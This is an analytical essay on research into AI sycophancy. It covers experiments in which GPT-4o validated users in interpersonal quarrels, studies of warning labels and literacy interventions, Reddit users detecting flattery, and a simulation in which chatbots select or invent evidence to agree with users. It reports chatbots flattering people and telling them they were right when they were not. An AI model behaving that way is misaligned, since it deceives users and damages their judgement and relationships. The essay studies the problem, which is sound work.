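The most direct test is Study 2b of the Science paper by Cheng and colleagues, which had 801 participants in the United States. Each participant imagined being the poster in one of four quarrels from r/AmITheAsshole. The forum had blamed the poster in all four. Participants then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. The researchers told some participants that another person had written the reply, and others that an AI system had.

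In fact, GPT-4o wrote every reply. The sycophantic ones were its own verdicts on the original posts. The critical ones were rewrites that kept its style but used a human commenter's arguments. After reading the reply, participants wrote a message to the other person in the quarrel and rated how right their own behaviour had been. They also rated their willingness to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. These are the estimated effects on each rating, in points on scales that run up to 7:

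| Rating | Effect of a sycophantic rather than a critical reply | Effect of the label "human" rather than "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| My behaviour was right | +1.55 | not significant |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.04 | not significant |
| Quality of the reply | +0.90 | +0.64 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.68 | +0.56 |
| Trust in the adviser's morals | +0.68 | +1.09 |
| Would ask this adviser again | +0.96 | +0.67 |

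Participants who read a sycophantic reply felt about 43% more in the right than those who read a critical one. Labeling the reply as AI had no significant effect on how right they felt or on their willingness to repair the relationship. It also did not significantly change how much sycophancy affected either rating.

Participants thought less of the adviser when they believed it was an AI. Believing that a person had written the reply raised their trust in the adviser's morals by more than reading a sycophantic reply did. But the AI's approval and criticism affected them about as much as a person's. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a similar gap between perception and influence.

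The lower trust does not by itself count against the neutrality view, because the moral trust scale covers consideration and goodwill as well as truthfulness and integrity. Someone could rate a machine low on goodwill and still think it impartial. The bigger problem for the neutrality view is that labeling the sycophantic replies as AI did not detectably increase their influence.

However, the experiment could have missed a real difference, because only about 200 people saw each combination of reply and label. The 95% confidence interval for sycophancy's effect on rightness runs from 1.21 to 1.88, which implies a margin of error of roughly 0.47 points for the difference between the two labels. Even if sycophancy had the same effect under both labels in this sample, the true effect could be about 30% larger or smaller with the AI label. For willingness to repair, the margin is more than 40%.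 The label probably matters less than what the reply says, but either source could still have a moderate advantage.

The experiment also had no neutral reply because, according to Cheng and colleagues, readers often took neutral replies as approval. The 1.55 points are therefore the difference between taking the user's side and condemning her, and an unknown part of that difference comes from criticism making people feel less right.

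Another difficulty is that the human adviser was a stranger, so participants had little reason to discount the adviser's approval. Praise from an AI could be more persuasive than praise from a friend even if it is no more persuasive than praise from a stranger.

Some participants may also have doubted that a person wrote GPT-4o's prose, just as nearly half of Morris and Maes's teaching assistant group doubted their label. That would have made the two labels' effects seem more alike than they are. But enough participants must have believed the label to produce the clear differences in trust.

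### Friendly replies and real quarrels

In Study 2a, all 804 participants knew that the reply came from an AI. Cheng and colleagues made its tone either warm and informal or neutral and machine-like. Sycophantic replies raised participants' sense of being right by 2.07 points and lowered their willingness to repair by 1.34. Tone had no significant effect on either rating and didn't significantly change the effect of sycophancy.

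The machine-like replies were not more convincing than the friendly ones, at least for verdicts on a quarrel, though they should have been if Scott-Sharoni's explanation were right. Tone did affect trust, since sycophancy raised moral trust less when the reply was warm.

In Study 3, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds. This tests flattery better than an imagined conflict does, because the behaviour is the participant's own. The researchers instructed the model to treat the user's actions as either justified (the sycophantic version) or unjustified. Those who talked to the sycophantic version felt 1.03 points (about 25%) more in the right and were 0.49 points (about 10%) less willing to repair the relationship.

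These effects are smaller than those in the imagined quarrels, perhaps because people had already made up their minds about events they had lived through. They are still substantial for a single conversation. But everyone in Study 3 knew they were talking to an AI, so the study can't show whether a person would have influenced them as much.

### What the objectivity ratings can and can't show

One result from Study 2b does support the neutrality view. The more objective participants thought the adviser was, the more a sycophantic reply raised their sense of being right (β = 0.72) and lowered their willingness to repair the conflict (β = −0.52). Cheng and colleagues connect this to the common misconception that machines are more objective than people, and warn that this belief makes sycophancy more dangerous.

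Cheng and colleagues randomly assigned the replies and the labels, but not how objective the adviser seemed, which participants could only judge after reading the reply. This can be misleading. Suppose, for example, that the replies influence nobody. Half of the participants think they behaved well and rate themselves 6, and the other half think they behaved badly and rate themselves 2. As naive realism predicts, everyone calls an adviser objective if it shares their opinion and biased if it doesn't.

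| Participants | Average rating after a sycophantic reply | Average rating after a critical reply | Apparent effect of sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those who call the adviser objective | 6 | 2 | +4 |
| Those who call the adviser biased | 2 | 6 | −4 |
| Everyone | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Someone analysing these data would conclude that sycophancy strongly influences people who think their adviser is objective, even though it influenced no one. The real experiment does show that sycophancy influenced people, because random assignment rules out other explanations for the overall difference. But its apparently greater influence on those who saw the adviser as objective could be partly or entirely due to people calling an adviser objective when it agreed with them.

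Other differences between participants could produce the same result. Someone who thinks an adviser is clever may both follow its advice and call it objective, without thinking much about its motives. Participants who only skimmed the reply would tend to be less influenced by it and to rate everything, including objectivity, near the middle of the scale.

The result is also not specific to machines, because it comes from the whole of Study 2b, in which about half of the participants thought they were judging a person. If people listen more to any adviser they consider fair, a chatbot benefits only if they consider it fairer than a person. The main article reports the label's effects on trust, quality and willingness to return, but not on perceived objectivity, so it doesn't show whether participants considered an adviser fairer when it was labelled "AI".

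In Study 2a, sycophancy also raised people's sense of being right more if they had a positive attitude to AI in general (β = 0.30). Participants reported these attitudes at the end of the survey, so the reply could have affected them too, although one reply is less likely to change someone's opinion of AI as a whole than her opinion of a particular adviser. This is reasonable evidence that enthusiasm for AI makes people easier to flatter, but people can be enthusiastic about AI for reasons other than its perceived objectivity, such as the time it saves them.

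A stronger test would change how neutral an adviser seems and measure its influence. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* did this with conversations about political misconceptions. Participants primed to see the model as politically biased found it less persuasive (d = −0.31), were less willing to have another such conversation (d = −0.20), and afterward trusted AI chatbots in general slightly less (d = −0.10).

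This supports the second step of the claim, since a machine apparently loses some influence when people stop seeing it as neutral. However, a person accused of bias would probably lose influence too. People may also resent a political bias more than a bias in their own favour.

### How often people called the AI objective

Cheng and colleagues write in the Science article that participants "frequently" described sycophantic models as objective, fair or honest. In their 2025 preprint, they measured how often by having GPT-4o search participants' written impressions of the AI for any mention that it was objective, unbiased or neutral. GPT-4o found such mentions in 7% of the comments on sycophantic replies and 8% of those on critical replies, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.18).

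One comment in fourteen is a small share, but according to the preprint it is a minimum, because people may have thought the AI was objective without writing it down. The comments show that some users see flattery as an impartial assessment, but not how common this is.

Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* infers that users could not tell when an AI was being overly agreeable, because the groups mentioned objectivity at similar rates. That is possible, but more than nine in ten participants in each group wrote nothing about objectivity, so we don't know what they thought about it. When Rathje and colleagues asked people directly, they rated agreeable chatbots as much less biased than disagreeable ones. If agreement makes an adviser seem objective, the comments should show the same pattern, but they don't. One reason may be that the search also counted remarks that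 the AI had not simply sided with the user, which people are more likely to make about a critical reply.

Stanford also suggests that users don't notice sycophancy because the models rarely told them outright that they were right, and used neutral, academic-sounding language instead. One user had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed, and the model replied that his actions "seem to stem from a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics" of the relationship. Such language may well make approval sound like analysis, but Study 2a gives little reason to think that it makes approval more persuasive, since friendly replies worked about as well.

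### Labels on political and legal arguments

Larger experiments have compared AI and human labels on political messages. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026), 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about one of four policies, such as paying college athletes. Some were told that the author was an expert AI model, some that it was a human policy expert, and the rest were told nothing about the author. On average, the messages changed support for the policy by 9.74 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

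The AI label made the messages 1.04 points less persuasive than the human label, which was not a significant difference. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.89 points less persuasive to 0.80 points more, or from about 30% less to about 8% more relative to the average change in support. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against the neutrality view than against the view that people listen less to machines. Older participants were significantly less persuaded when messages carried the AI label than when they carried the human one.

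The labels described both authors as experts, which may have reduced the difference between them. Gallegos and colleagues also suggest that factual messages may persuade people whoever wrote them. They collected the data in 2024, and opinions of AI may have changed since.

A non-significant difference is only weak evidence that two labels have the same effect. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) used an equivalence test, which is better because it checks whether a difference large enough to matter can be ruled out. The study set that threshold in advance at 3.7 points on a 100-point scale. Its 1,500 British participants talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy, either with or without a prominent label saying it was an AI. Support rose by 13.1 points with the label and 12.6 without it, and the test ruled out a difference of 3.7 points or more.

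However, the result is weak evidence about whether machines and people differ in influence, because at least 98% of participants in every group knew they were talking to an AI. Reminding them of this made practically no difference, though revealing the chatbot's persuasive purpose did reduce its influence.

Aydin and Malle (2024), in *Dissociated Responses to AI*, tested advice on two difficult legal cases. Participants read about a prisoner seeking parole or a defendant pleading insanity and rated which decision they supported. They then read an argument from either a "legal advisor" or an "AI legal advisor", and rated their support again. In the first experiment, with 196 people, the arguments moved opinions by 5 to 9 points out of 100, with no significant difference between the two advisors.

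In the second experiment, 211 people each read one case and heard the human and the AI argue for opposite decisions. This gave them an easy opportunity to side with the human, but again both advisers were about equally persuasive. Their opinions of the advisers were much less equal:

| Second experiment | Human adviser | AI adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Approval, parole case (0–100) | 62.1 | 50.6 |
| Approval, insanity case (0–100) | 68.7 | 45.4 |
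| Trust in the adviser's competence (0–5) | 3.47 | 3.14 |
| Trust in the adviser's morals (0–5) | 3.48 | 2.54 |

Aydin and Malle also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit two hypotheses. In three of their four tests, the data were four to six times as likely if the type of adviser made no difference to persuasion as if it did. In the fourth, they were about twice as likely. The researchers call the three higher figures strong evidence, though by the usual guidelines that evidence is moderate.

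How much Aydin and Malle's participants trusted an adviser was almost unrelated to how much its argument changed their minds. In Study 2b, lower trust in the AI could in theory have cancelled out an advantage from seeming objective, but it is unlikely to have cancelled out a large one if trust and persuasion were as weakly related there. However, Aydin and Malle's participants were judging strangers' cases and had nothing to gain from either decision, and trust may matter more when people are being judged themselves.

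The evidence on conspiracy theories doesn't show an advantage for machines either. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that conversations with a language model reduced these beliefs even when people thought it was human. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, concluded that chatbots succeed despite being seen as AI. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* reports that in Ballot and colleagues' experiment with 554 people, conspiracy beliefs about COVID-19 fell further when participants thought they were talking to a human.

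*Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* summarises a meta-analysis of 121 experiments with 53,977 people, which found that AI and human communicators were equally good at changing attitudes and behaviour, but AI was less effective at changing intentions. None of this research was about praise. Still, if people generally gave machines extra credit for being neutral, some of that credit should probably have shown up in political arguments, where suspicion of bias is common.

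### Why the label can help with estimates and hurt with dating

In some experiments, people were clearly more influenced by advice from a machine. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked people to make an estimate, gave them the same numerical advice described as coming from either an algorithm or other people, and let them revise their estimate. They measured "weight on advice", which is how far a person moves her estimate divided by the gap between her first estimate and the advice. For example, if she guesses that someone weighs 143 pounds, hears 163 and changes her guess to 153, her weight on advice is 50%.

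| Task | Weight on advice from an algorithm | Weight on the same advice from people |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing a person's weight from a photograph | 45% | 30% |
| Predicting a song's place in the charts | 37% | 21% |
| Predicting whether one person will be attracted to another | 38% | 26% |

These are moderate effects (d = 0.42 for the photograph and 0.44 for attraction). The attraction result surprised other researchers, 119 of whom had predicted, on average, that people would give more weight to the human advice.

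The neutrality view explains little of these results. Both sources were impartial, since nobody has a social reason to flatter a stranger in a photograph by misjudging his weight. Participants probably thought the algorithm was better at estimating. In the terms of Yang and Sundar's scale, they were responding to the machine's expertise, and its fairness mattered little. They may also have had a fairly narrow idea of what an algorithm was. When Logg and colleagues asked people to define the term, the most common answers described mathematics, equations or calculations, which don't closely resemble a chatbot that gives compliments.

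Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019), in *Let the Machine Decide*, summarise six experiments with more than 56,000 participants. People trusted algorithms more for tasks that seemed objective, meaning based on measurable facts, than for tasks that seemed to need intuition or emotion. One experiment used online advertisements for financial and dating advice. For financial advice, people clicked on the advertisement for a human adviser 1.8% of the time and the one for an algorithm 1.6% of the time. For dating advice, the figures were 2.1% and 0.5%.

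The two experiments measured different things, which may explain why this seems to conflict with Logg and colleagues' result for romantic attraction. Logg and colleagues' participants predicted how a fictional person would rate a date, and they received the advice whether they wanted it or not. Castelo and colleagues measured whether people wanted an algorithm's help with their own love lives. As in Study 2b, people may be reluctant to consult a machine but still be influenced by its advice.

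People can also come to see the same task as more objective. Castelo and colleagues found that people were more willing to rely on an algorithm to recommend a romantic partner after reading that quantitative analysis helps with such recommendations. They also asked people to predict a stock index and described share prices as driven either by numerical indicators or by feelings. Participants relied on an algorithm much less when told that feelings drove prices, unless they had also read that algorithms can do humanlike things such as composing music and understanding emotions. That exception may matter for today's chatbots, because users see them do such things every day.

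A later meta-analysis of more than 160 studies, with over 80,000 participants, found a similar pattern. According to MIT Sloan, people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a human and the task doesn't need a personal approach. A quarrel with a friend or relative does call for a personal approach, so the AI label should have been at a disadvantage in Study 2b. The label lowered ratings of trust and quality but did not detectably reduce influence.

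A defender of the neutrality view could use this to argue that Cheng and colleagues tested the wrong kind of praise. "You did nothing wrong" is a moral judgment, and the legal experiments show that people especially doubt machines' moral judgment. If an AI can match a human where people trust it least, it might outdo a human when praising something people think machines understand. "Your proof is correct" is praise of that kind. "Your idea is exciting" is closer to dating advice, and "your idea is original" falls somewhere between the two. Castelo and colleagues' results suggest that a chatbot could make praise for an idea sound more objective by adding a number, such as 9 out of 10 for novelty.

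The experiments also differ in whether the adviser gave reasons. Logg and colleagues' participants saw only a number, so they could judge it only by its source, and the label mattered. Cheng and colleagues, Gallegos and colleagues, and Aydin and Malle gave people arguments they could assess, and the label made no significant difference. If this explains the different results, the label should matter most for praise without reasons, such as a score or a one-line verdict, and less for praise from chatbots, which usually explain it at length.

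Expertise may also change how people respond. Logg and colleagues gave the same forecasting questions to 301 members of the public and 70 US government national security professionals. The public gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from people, but the professionals gave little weight to either. Because the advice was mostly good, the professionals' forecasts were less accurate than the public's when the advice came from an algorithm. The same resistance could protect an expert from a chatbot that praises everything. But the professionals were resisting advice to change their minds, and a researcher who already likes her idea doesn't have that reason to resist praise.

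## Whether knowing about sycophancy weakens its effect

If people believe a chatbot's praise because they think the chatbot is neutral, telling them that it isn't should make the praise less convincing. A warning should help less if the rival explanations are right. Chan and Sengupta's participants recognised a store's flattery and still responded to it. A user who has heard good reasons from a chatbot can accept that chatbots flatter people and still find the reasons good.

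Whether knowing about sycophancy weakens its effect depends a lot on what people know. Chatbot users may have read a general warning, may notice flattery as it happens, or may know how the chatbot chooses its replies. Similarly, the owner of a bathroom scale that reads two kilos light may have read that such scales are often inaccurate, may have noticed that hers reads lower than the one at the gym, or may know that it takes off exactly two kilos. Only the last of these lets her work out what she weighs. Researchers have tested the first two kinds of knowledge about chatbots on people and the third in simulations.

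### General warnings

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Lujain Ibrahim, Myra Cheng and colleagues describe an experiment with 2,610 people, published in June 2026. Each participant had been in a dispute like one of four examples, such as leaving someone out or getting involved in someone else's business. They discussed it with GPT-4o over eight turns. The researchers had instructed the model to treat everyone's behaviour as reasonable and justified, so all participants got the sycophantic version. Only the banner above the chat differed:

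- One group saw no banner.
- The basic banner read "This chatbot is AI, not human."
- The sycophancy banner said that the chatbot was AI and added, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong."
- The impact banner repeated this and said that such behaviour had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

The basic banner made no significant difference on any measure, although recent legislative proposals concentrate on this kind of disclosure. The two explicit warnings lowered moral trust in the chatbot (d = −0.18 for the sycophancy banner and −0.16 for the impact banner) and its perceived objectivity (d = −0.11 for both banners), and made people less inclined to use it again. Participants who saw these warnings still felt as understood and cared for as those who saw no banner. Neither warning significantly changed how right people felt or how willing they were to repair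 the relationship.

The researchers conclude that warnings may offer "a false sense of protection". But by their own rule, most of the results are too uncertain to show that the warnings failed. They decided in advance that an improvement of less than 0.15 standard deviations would be too small to matter, and that they would call a banner ineffective only if the whole 95% confidence interval lay below that figure. In the table, a positive number means the banner helped, by making people feel less in the right or more willing to make amends.

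| Outcome | Banner | Improvement (d) | 95% confidence interval | Result under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | Basic | 0.05 | −0.06 to 0.15 | On the borderline |
| Feeling in the right | Sycophancy | 0.08 | −0.03 to 0.19 | Inconclusive |
| Feeling in the right | Impact | 0.09 | −0.02 to 0.20 | Inconclusive |
| Willingness to repair | Basic | 0.03 | −0.08 to 0.14 | No meaningful improvement |
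| Willingness to repair | Sycophancy | 0.06 | −0.05 to 0.17 | Inconclusive |
| Willingness to repair | Impact | −0.01 | −0.12 to 0.09 | No meaningful improvement |

Only two of the six results clearly show that a banner was ineffective, and one of those is for the basic banner, which didn't mention sycophancy. The best-supported negative finding is that the impact banner did not make people meaningfully more willing to repair the relationship. It is still unclear whether the explicit warnings made people feel slightly less in the right.

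The gap between perception and influence is also less clear than the paper's title suggests. The explicit warnings lowered perceived objectivity by 0.11 standard deviations, and people's sense of being right by 0.08 and 0.09. Only the first change is statistically significant, but the estimates are too close to show that the warnings affected perceived objectivity more than people's sense of being right. The contrast is stronger for moral trust and willingness to repair.

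The experiment also cannot rule out perceived objectivity as a mediator, because the warnings barely changed it. Perceived objectivity fell by 0.11 standard deviations. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, that is equivalent to one participant in six lowering their rating by one point. If making an adviser seem one standard deviation less objective makes people feel 0.3 standard deviations less in the right, the warnings should reduce that feeling by 0.11 × 0.3, or about 0.03 standard deviations. An experiment would need roughly 14,400 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small, and this one had about 650. Even if the whole fall in perceived objectivity carried over to people's sense of being right, the effect would be 0.11, which lies within the confidence intervals for both explicit warnings.

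The study shows that a banner is a weak way to change how objective a chatbot seems. It provides little evidence about what would happen if people stopped seeing the chatbot as objective. Testing this properly would require a warning several times as effective at changing that belief.

The researchers suggest that the banners may have had so little effect because people readily accept that a bias affects others but doubt that it affects them. Naive realism would have the same result. The sycophancy banner warned people that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, but someone who thinks she behaved well in a quarrel has no reason to apply that warning to herself. The researchers also suggest that sycophancy may work by making people feel understood, and the banners did not change that feeling.

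### A warning that did reduce persuasion

A different warning worked much better. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) ran two experiments in which 3,208 Americans discussed politics with a chatbot that was trying to change their minds. Some participants first read a short warning that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can have motives other than giving accurate information, and may emphasise one side of an issue. Across the two experiments, the warning reduced the change in people's views by 48% (confidence interval 37% to 60%), or about two points on a 100-point scale.

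The second experiment also included a group that learned which side the chatbot would argue. This more specific warning reduced persuasion by 3.5 points, hardly more than the general warning's 3.2 points. The estimates are imprecise, but people apparently didn't need to know the chatbot's exact instructions to resist it.

This is some of the best evidence for the neutrality view. The warning directly contradicted the belief that a machine has no motives, and the chatbot's influence fell by about half. However, Orchinik and Rand did not test whether the warning worked by making the chatbot seem less objective, and a similar warning about a human lobbyist might work just as well. The warning also had no significant effect on people's trust in generative AI as a whole. The banners, by contrast, lowered trust in the chatbot without detectably reducing its influence. However, a user could keep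 trusting AI in general while becoming more careful about one chatbot.

The most obvious difference between the two studies is whether the chatbot agreed with the participant. Orchinik and Rand's chatbots argued against the participant's opinion, except when that opinion was near the middle of the scale. Their warning therefore gave most people a reason to keep a view they already held. A warning about sycophancy gives people a reason to doubt a chatbot that agrees with them, which is much less welcome. A researcher who reads that chatbots can be biased might dismiss a chatbot's criticism of her idea for that reason but still enjoy its praise.

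A third study supports this explanation. *Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models* (Marvel and Ju, 2026) tested warning labels on sycophantic AI in political discussions. According to Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, the labels did not reduce the overconfidence that sycophancy causes. If warnings worked simply because the topic was politics, they should have worked there too. But the studies measured different outcomes, overconfidence in Marvel and Ju and changes of opinion in Orchinik and Rand.

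The design of the experiments may also explain part of the difference. Orchinik and Rand asked about people's views before and after the conversation, which makes small changes easier to detect, while the banner experiment asked only afterwards. Even so, the researchers would probably have noticed if the banners had halved sycophancy's effect. In Study 3 of the Science paper, a similar conversation made people feel 1.03 points more in the right than a conversation with a critical chatbot did. If the standard deviation was 1.5, that difference is about 0.69 standard deviations. The most favourable figure in the impact banner's interval, 0.20 standard deviations, would remove only 29% of it. The share could be larger if the comparison were with a neutral chatbot.

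### Teaching people how chatbots work

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested a short lesson with 36 Estonian students in their last year of school. Nineteen of them spent about four minutes reading a text that explained how ChatGPT works, what its limitations are and how to use it well. The other 17 read only a general introduction. All of them then solved eight maths puzzles with recommendations from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong.

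| | Read the full text | Read only the introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong recommendations | 49% | 56% |
| Accepted correct recommendations | 63% | 81% |

The small difference for wrong recommendations could easily be chance, but the larger one for correct recommendations was statistically significant (d = 0.78). So the text made students more suspicious of ChatGPT without making them better at telling when it was wrong. Students who read only the introduction were 25 percentage points more likely to accept a correct answer than a wrong one, compared with 14 points for those who read the full text.

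These figures are rough because there were so few students, and the text may have been a poor lesson. Those who read it felt they knew more about how ChatGPT works, but not significantly more about its limitations. They were also given wrong answers to puzzles, not compliments. Still, a warning about sycophancy would do some harm if it made people equally sceptical of everything a chatbot told them. A useful lesson would teach people to doubt a sycophantic chatbot's praise but listen to its rare criticism.

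Longer training may do better. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), 116 students aged 13 to 15 worked on science tasks with an AI, and some had attended a two-hour workshop two days earlier. The trained students asked more follow-up questions and were better at judging whether the AI's answers were correct. But the workshop did not try to teach them to spot sycophancy, and students can check an answer about science more easily than a judgment of their talent.

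### Noticing flattery during a conversation

Users may not need a warning if the flattery is obvious enough. In Sun and Wang's experiment, compliments combined with agreement backfired. Participants discussed self-driving cars with versions of GPT-4o that either kept a balanced position or gradually moved towards the participant's opinion, in either a warm or a detached tone. Participants then rated how authentic the agent seemed on a seven-point scale.

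| Tone | Agent kept its position | Agent adopted the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Warm | 4.03 | 3.55 |
| Detached | 3.71 | 4.09 |

Sun and Wang found that participants saw a warm agent as less authentic when it changed its position, but saw a detached agent as more authentic when it did the same. The warm agents that changed position reminded some participants of a human "yes man". Sun and Wang infer the loss of trust in these agents from a mediation analysis, in which people who found an agent less authentic also trusted it less.

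The detached agents' results fit the neutrality view quite well. People seem less likely to suspect an agent of agreeing out of politeness when it sounds like a machine. But they didn't necessarily notice that it had changed its position. When asked whether the agent's opinions had moved towards their own, participants gave the agents that adapted an average of 4.58 out of 7 and those that kept their position 4.01, a small difference given that the researchers had deliberately built in the adaptation.

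Some people noticed that the chatbot agreed with them and took it as a compliment. One 26-year-old man wrote that it seemed to agree with him, but he attributed this to his "making good points" rather than to its programming. He had noticed the behaviour a warning would have described without becoming suspicious.

People's opinions of self-driving cars were about the same after the conversation as before, whichever agent they had talked to. The experiment therefore shows when people find a sycophantic agent suspicious, but not whether suspicion protects them, since there was no influence to resist. University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* (2026) describes one of Sun and Wang's proposals, that assistants should signal when they adapt their replies to the user. Because the signal would appear at the moment of flattery, it might be harder to ignore than a banner that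 shows the same message throughout, but it would also have to work on people like the man who thought he had earned the agreement.

An earlier experiment shows that people can notice sycophancy and still go along with it. Carro (2024), in *Flattering to Deceive*, asked 100 people factual questions, such as the month in which Napoleon died. Half used standard ChatGPT, and half used a version Carro had built to agree with whatever they guessed. After the first question, using the chatbot was optional. In the standard group, 47 of the 50 used it and followed its answers on all three questions, compared with 29 in the sycophantic group. Trust scores fell in the sycophantic group and rose in the standard group.

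Sixteen of those 29 participants never learned the correct answers. Fifteen of the sixteen said the chatbot's responses were neither reliable nor accurate, and most of them explained that it just agreed with them. They still followed it every time, but because the chatbot repeated their own guesses, following it only meant keeping those guesses. They may have ignored it completely, so the result doesn't show that the chatbot influenced people who distrusted it. Carro's chatbot was also much more blatantly sycophantic than an ordinary assistant.

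### How regular users detect it

People who use chatbots every day have more chances to notice sycophancy. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT from the second half of 2025. Users most easily spotted stock praise, such as a reply that began by calling the question beautiful or fantastic. Other users compared ChatGPT's answer with a different model's or with a book, or noticed that ChatGPT reversed its position when they rephrased a question.

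The most informative method was to submit something bad on purpose. One user who relied on ChatGPT for a start-up gave it weak business ideas and found that it supported them all. This method tests how often a chatbot praises bad work, which is what a user most needs to know about its praise. Users can't learn this by counting compliments or comparing their wording.

Some people then wrote instructions telling ChatGPT to challenge them, switched to another model or stopped asking ChatGPT for personal advice. Others knew about the sycophancy and still welcomed the validation, especially if they were lonely or recovering from trauma. By the researchers' rough count, about 10% of the discussion expressed positive feelings about sycophancy and related behaviour, and about 9% expressed negative ones.

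One user made a habit of skipping the compliments to get to the content. This is a sensible way to save time, but in Rathje and colleagues' third experiment it was the one-sided facts that changed attitudes. Skipping the compliments does not correct for how the evidence was selected.

Many of the users believed that OpenAI had made ChatGPT agreeable on purpose, to keep people using it. Only about 0.05% of the discussion mentioned training on human preferences. The neutrality argument that people can't discount a machine's praise only works if they can't think of a motive for it. These users attributed a motive to OpenAI, which gave them a reason to be suspicious of the praise whether or not they were right about the company's intentions.

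All of this evidence comes from people who discuss AI on a forum, whose posts Noshin and colleagues found by searching for words related to sycophancy. So the study can't show how many users never notice it. It also doesn't measure whether those who did notice were less influenced. One user said that ChatGPT's praise had convinced them their project would succeed, and that they lost all motivation when they realised the praise was insincere. Awareness did weaken the effect for that person, but it came late and was painful.

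*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) cites the cases of Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe during weeks of chatbot conversations that he was trapped in a false universe, and Allan Brooks, who became convinced that he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Transcripts show that both men eventually suspected their chatbots of sycophancy but kept spiralling into delusion. Two extreme cases can't show how often this happens, but they raise the question of whether a more careful reasoner would have escaped.

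### Knowing how the chatbot chooses its replies

Chandra and colleagues answer this with a simulated user who follows Bayes' rule perfectly. She wants to know which of two possibilities is true. Their example is whether vaccines are safe, but it could equally be whether a researcher's idea works. Suppose that it doesn't. She starts out undecided, and each round of the conversation has four steps:

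1. The user tells the chatbot which answer she favours, choosing at random according to her current belief. If she is 70% sure that the idea works, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately looks at two pieces of evidence. Each has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth and a 40% chance of pointing to the falsehood.
3. The chatbot reports one piece. With probability π, it reports whatever best supports the answer she has just given, and invents it if necessary. Otherwise it picks one of the two at random and reports it honestly.
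4. The user updates her belief and the next round begins.

The variable π is the chatbot's rate of sycophancy. At 0 the chatbot is impartial, and at 1 it always tells the user what she wants to hear. Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each of eleven values of π. They counted the conversations in which the user ever became at least 99% sure of the falsehood, an outcome they call a catastrophic delusional spiral.

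The "naive" user assumes that π is 0. She represents perceived objectivity, because her only mistake is thinking that the chatbot is impartial. She treats each report as an honest random sample, so a report in favour of one answer multiplies that answer's odds by 60/40, or 1.5. To become 99% sure of the falsehood, she needs to hear twelve more reports for it than against it. If the chatbot is impartial, the chance that this ever happens is (2/3)^12, or about 0.8%.

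Sycophancy makes a delusional spiral much more likely by tying the evidence to what the user already believes. If π is 0.8 and she is undecided, the next report has a 48% chance of supporting the falsehood. If a few unlucky reports make her 90% sure of it, the chance rises to 80%, and those reports make her surer still. The chatbot has no set belief to promote, and the same process quickly makes some simulated users certain of the truth and others certain of the falsehood. When π is 1, half of the conversations end in a delusional spiral, because the result depends only on which way she first happens to lean. Even when π is 0.1, spirals are significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot.

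The "informed" user knows the chatbot's two strategies but not π, the probability that it uses the sycophantic one. At first she considers every value of π from 0 to 1 equally likely. After each reply, she updates her beliefs about both π and her idea. If the chatbot's evidence keeps matching what she has just said, she concludes that π is high and gives the evidence less weight.

Chandra and colleagues also tested a chatbot that can't invent evidence. When it is sycophantic, it reports whichever of its two true pieces of evidence suits the user better.

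| | Chatbot may invent evidence | Chatbot reports only true evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Naive user | Spirals become more common as π rises, reaching 50% at π = 1 | Less common, but above the impartial baseline from π = 0.1 |
| Informed user | Much less common; above the baseline for π from 0.1 to 0.5, and falling from 0.6 | Much less common than for the naive user, but above the baseline from π = 0.2 |

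Awareness therefore greatly reduces the risk without removing it, although the paper's title stresses the risk that remains. Someone who reasons perfectly from correct assumptions should be wrong about once in every hundred times that she becomes 99% sure. So the informed user can't become falsely certain in more than about 1% of conversations, averaged over all the values of π she considers possible. The rate can be higher for some values, but it stays far below the naive user's 50%. Chandra and colleagues reply that small risks matter for products with so many users, and quote OpenAI's Sam Altman, who noted that 0.1% of a billion users is a million people.

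A chatbot can mislead even someone who knows exactly what it is doing. Chandra and colleagues compare this to a result in economics called Bayesian persuasion. Suppose 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty, and a judge convicts whenever guilt is at least 50% likely. A prosecutor arranges investigations that incriminate all 30 guilty defendants and 30 innocent ones. Knowing this, the judge correctly concludes that an incriminated defendant is 50% likely to be guilty, so she convicts 60 people, twice as many as are guilty. Her beliefs are right on average, but the prosecutor's choice of evidence still changes what she does. Similarly, an informed user can interpret a chatbot's reports correctly and still be misled by an unlucky selection of them.

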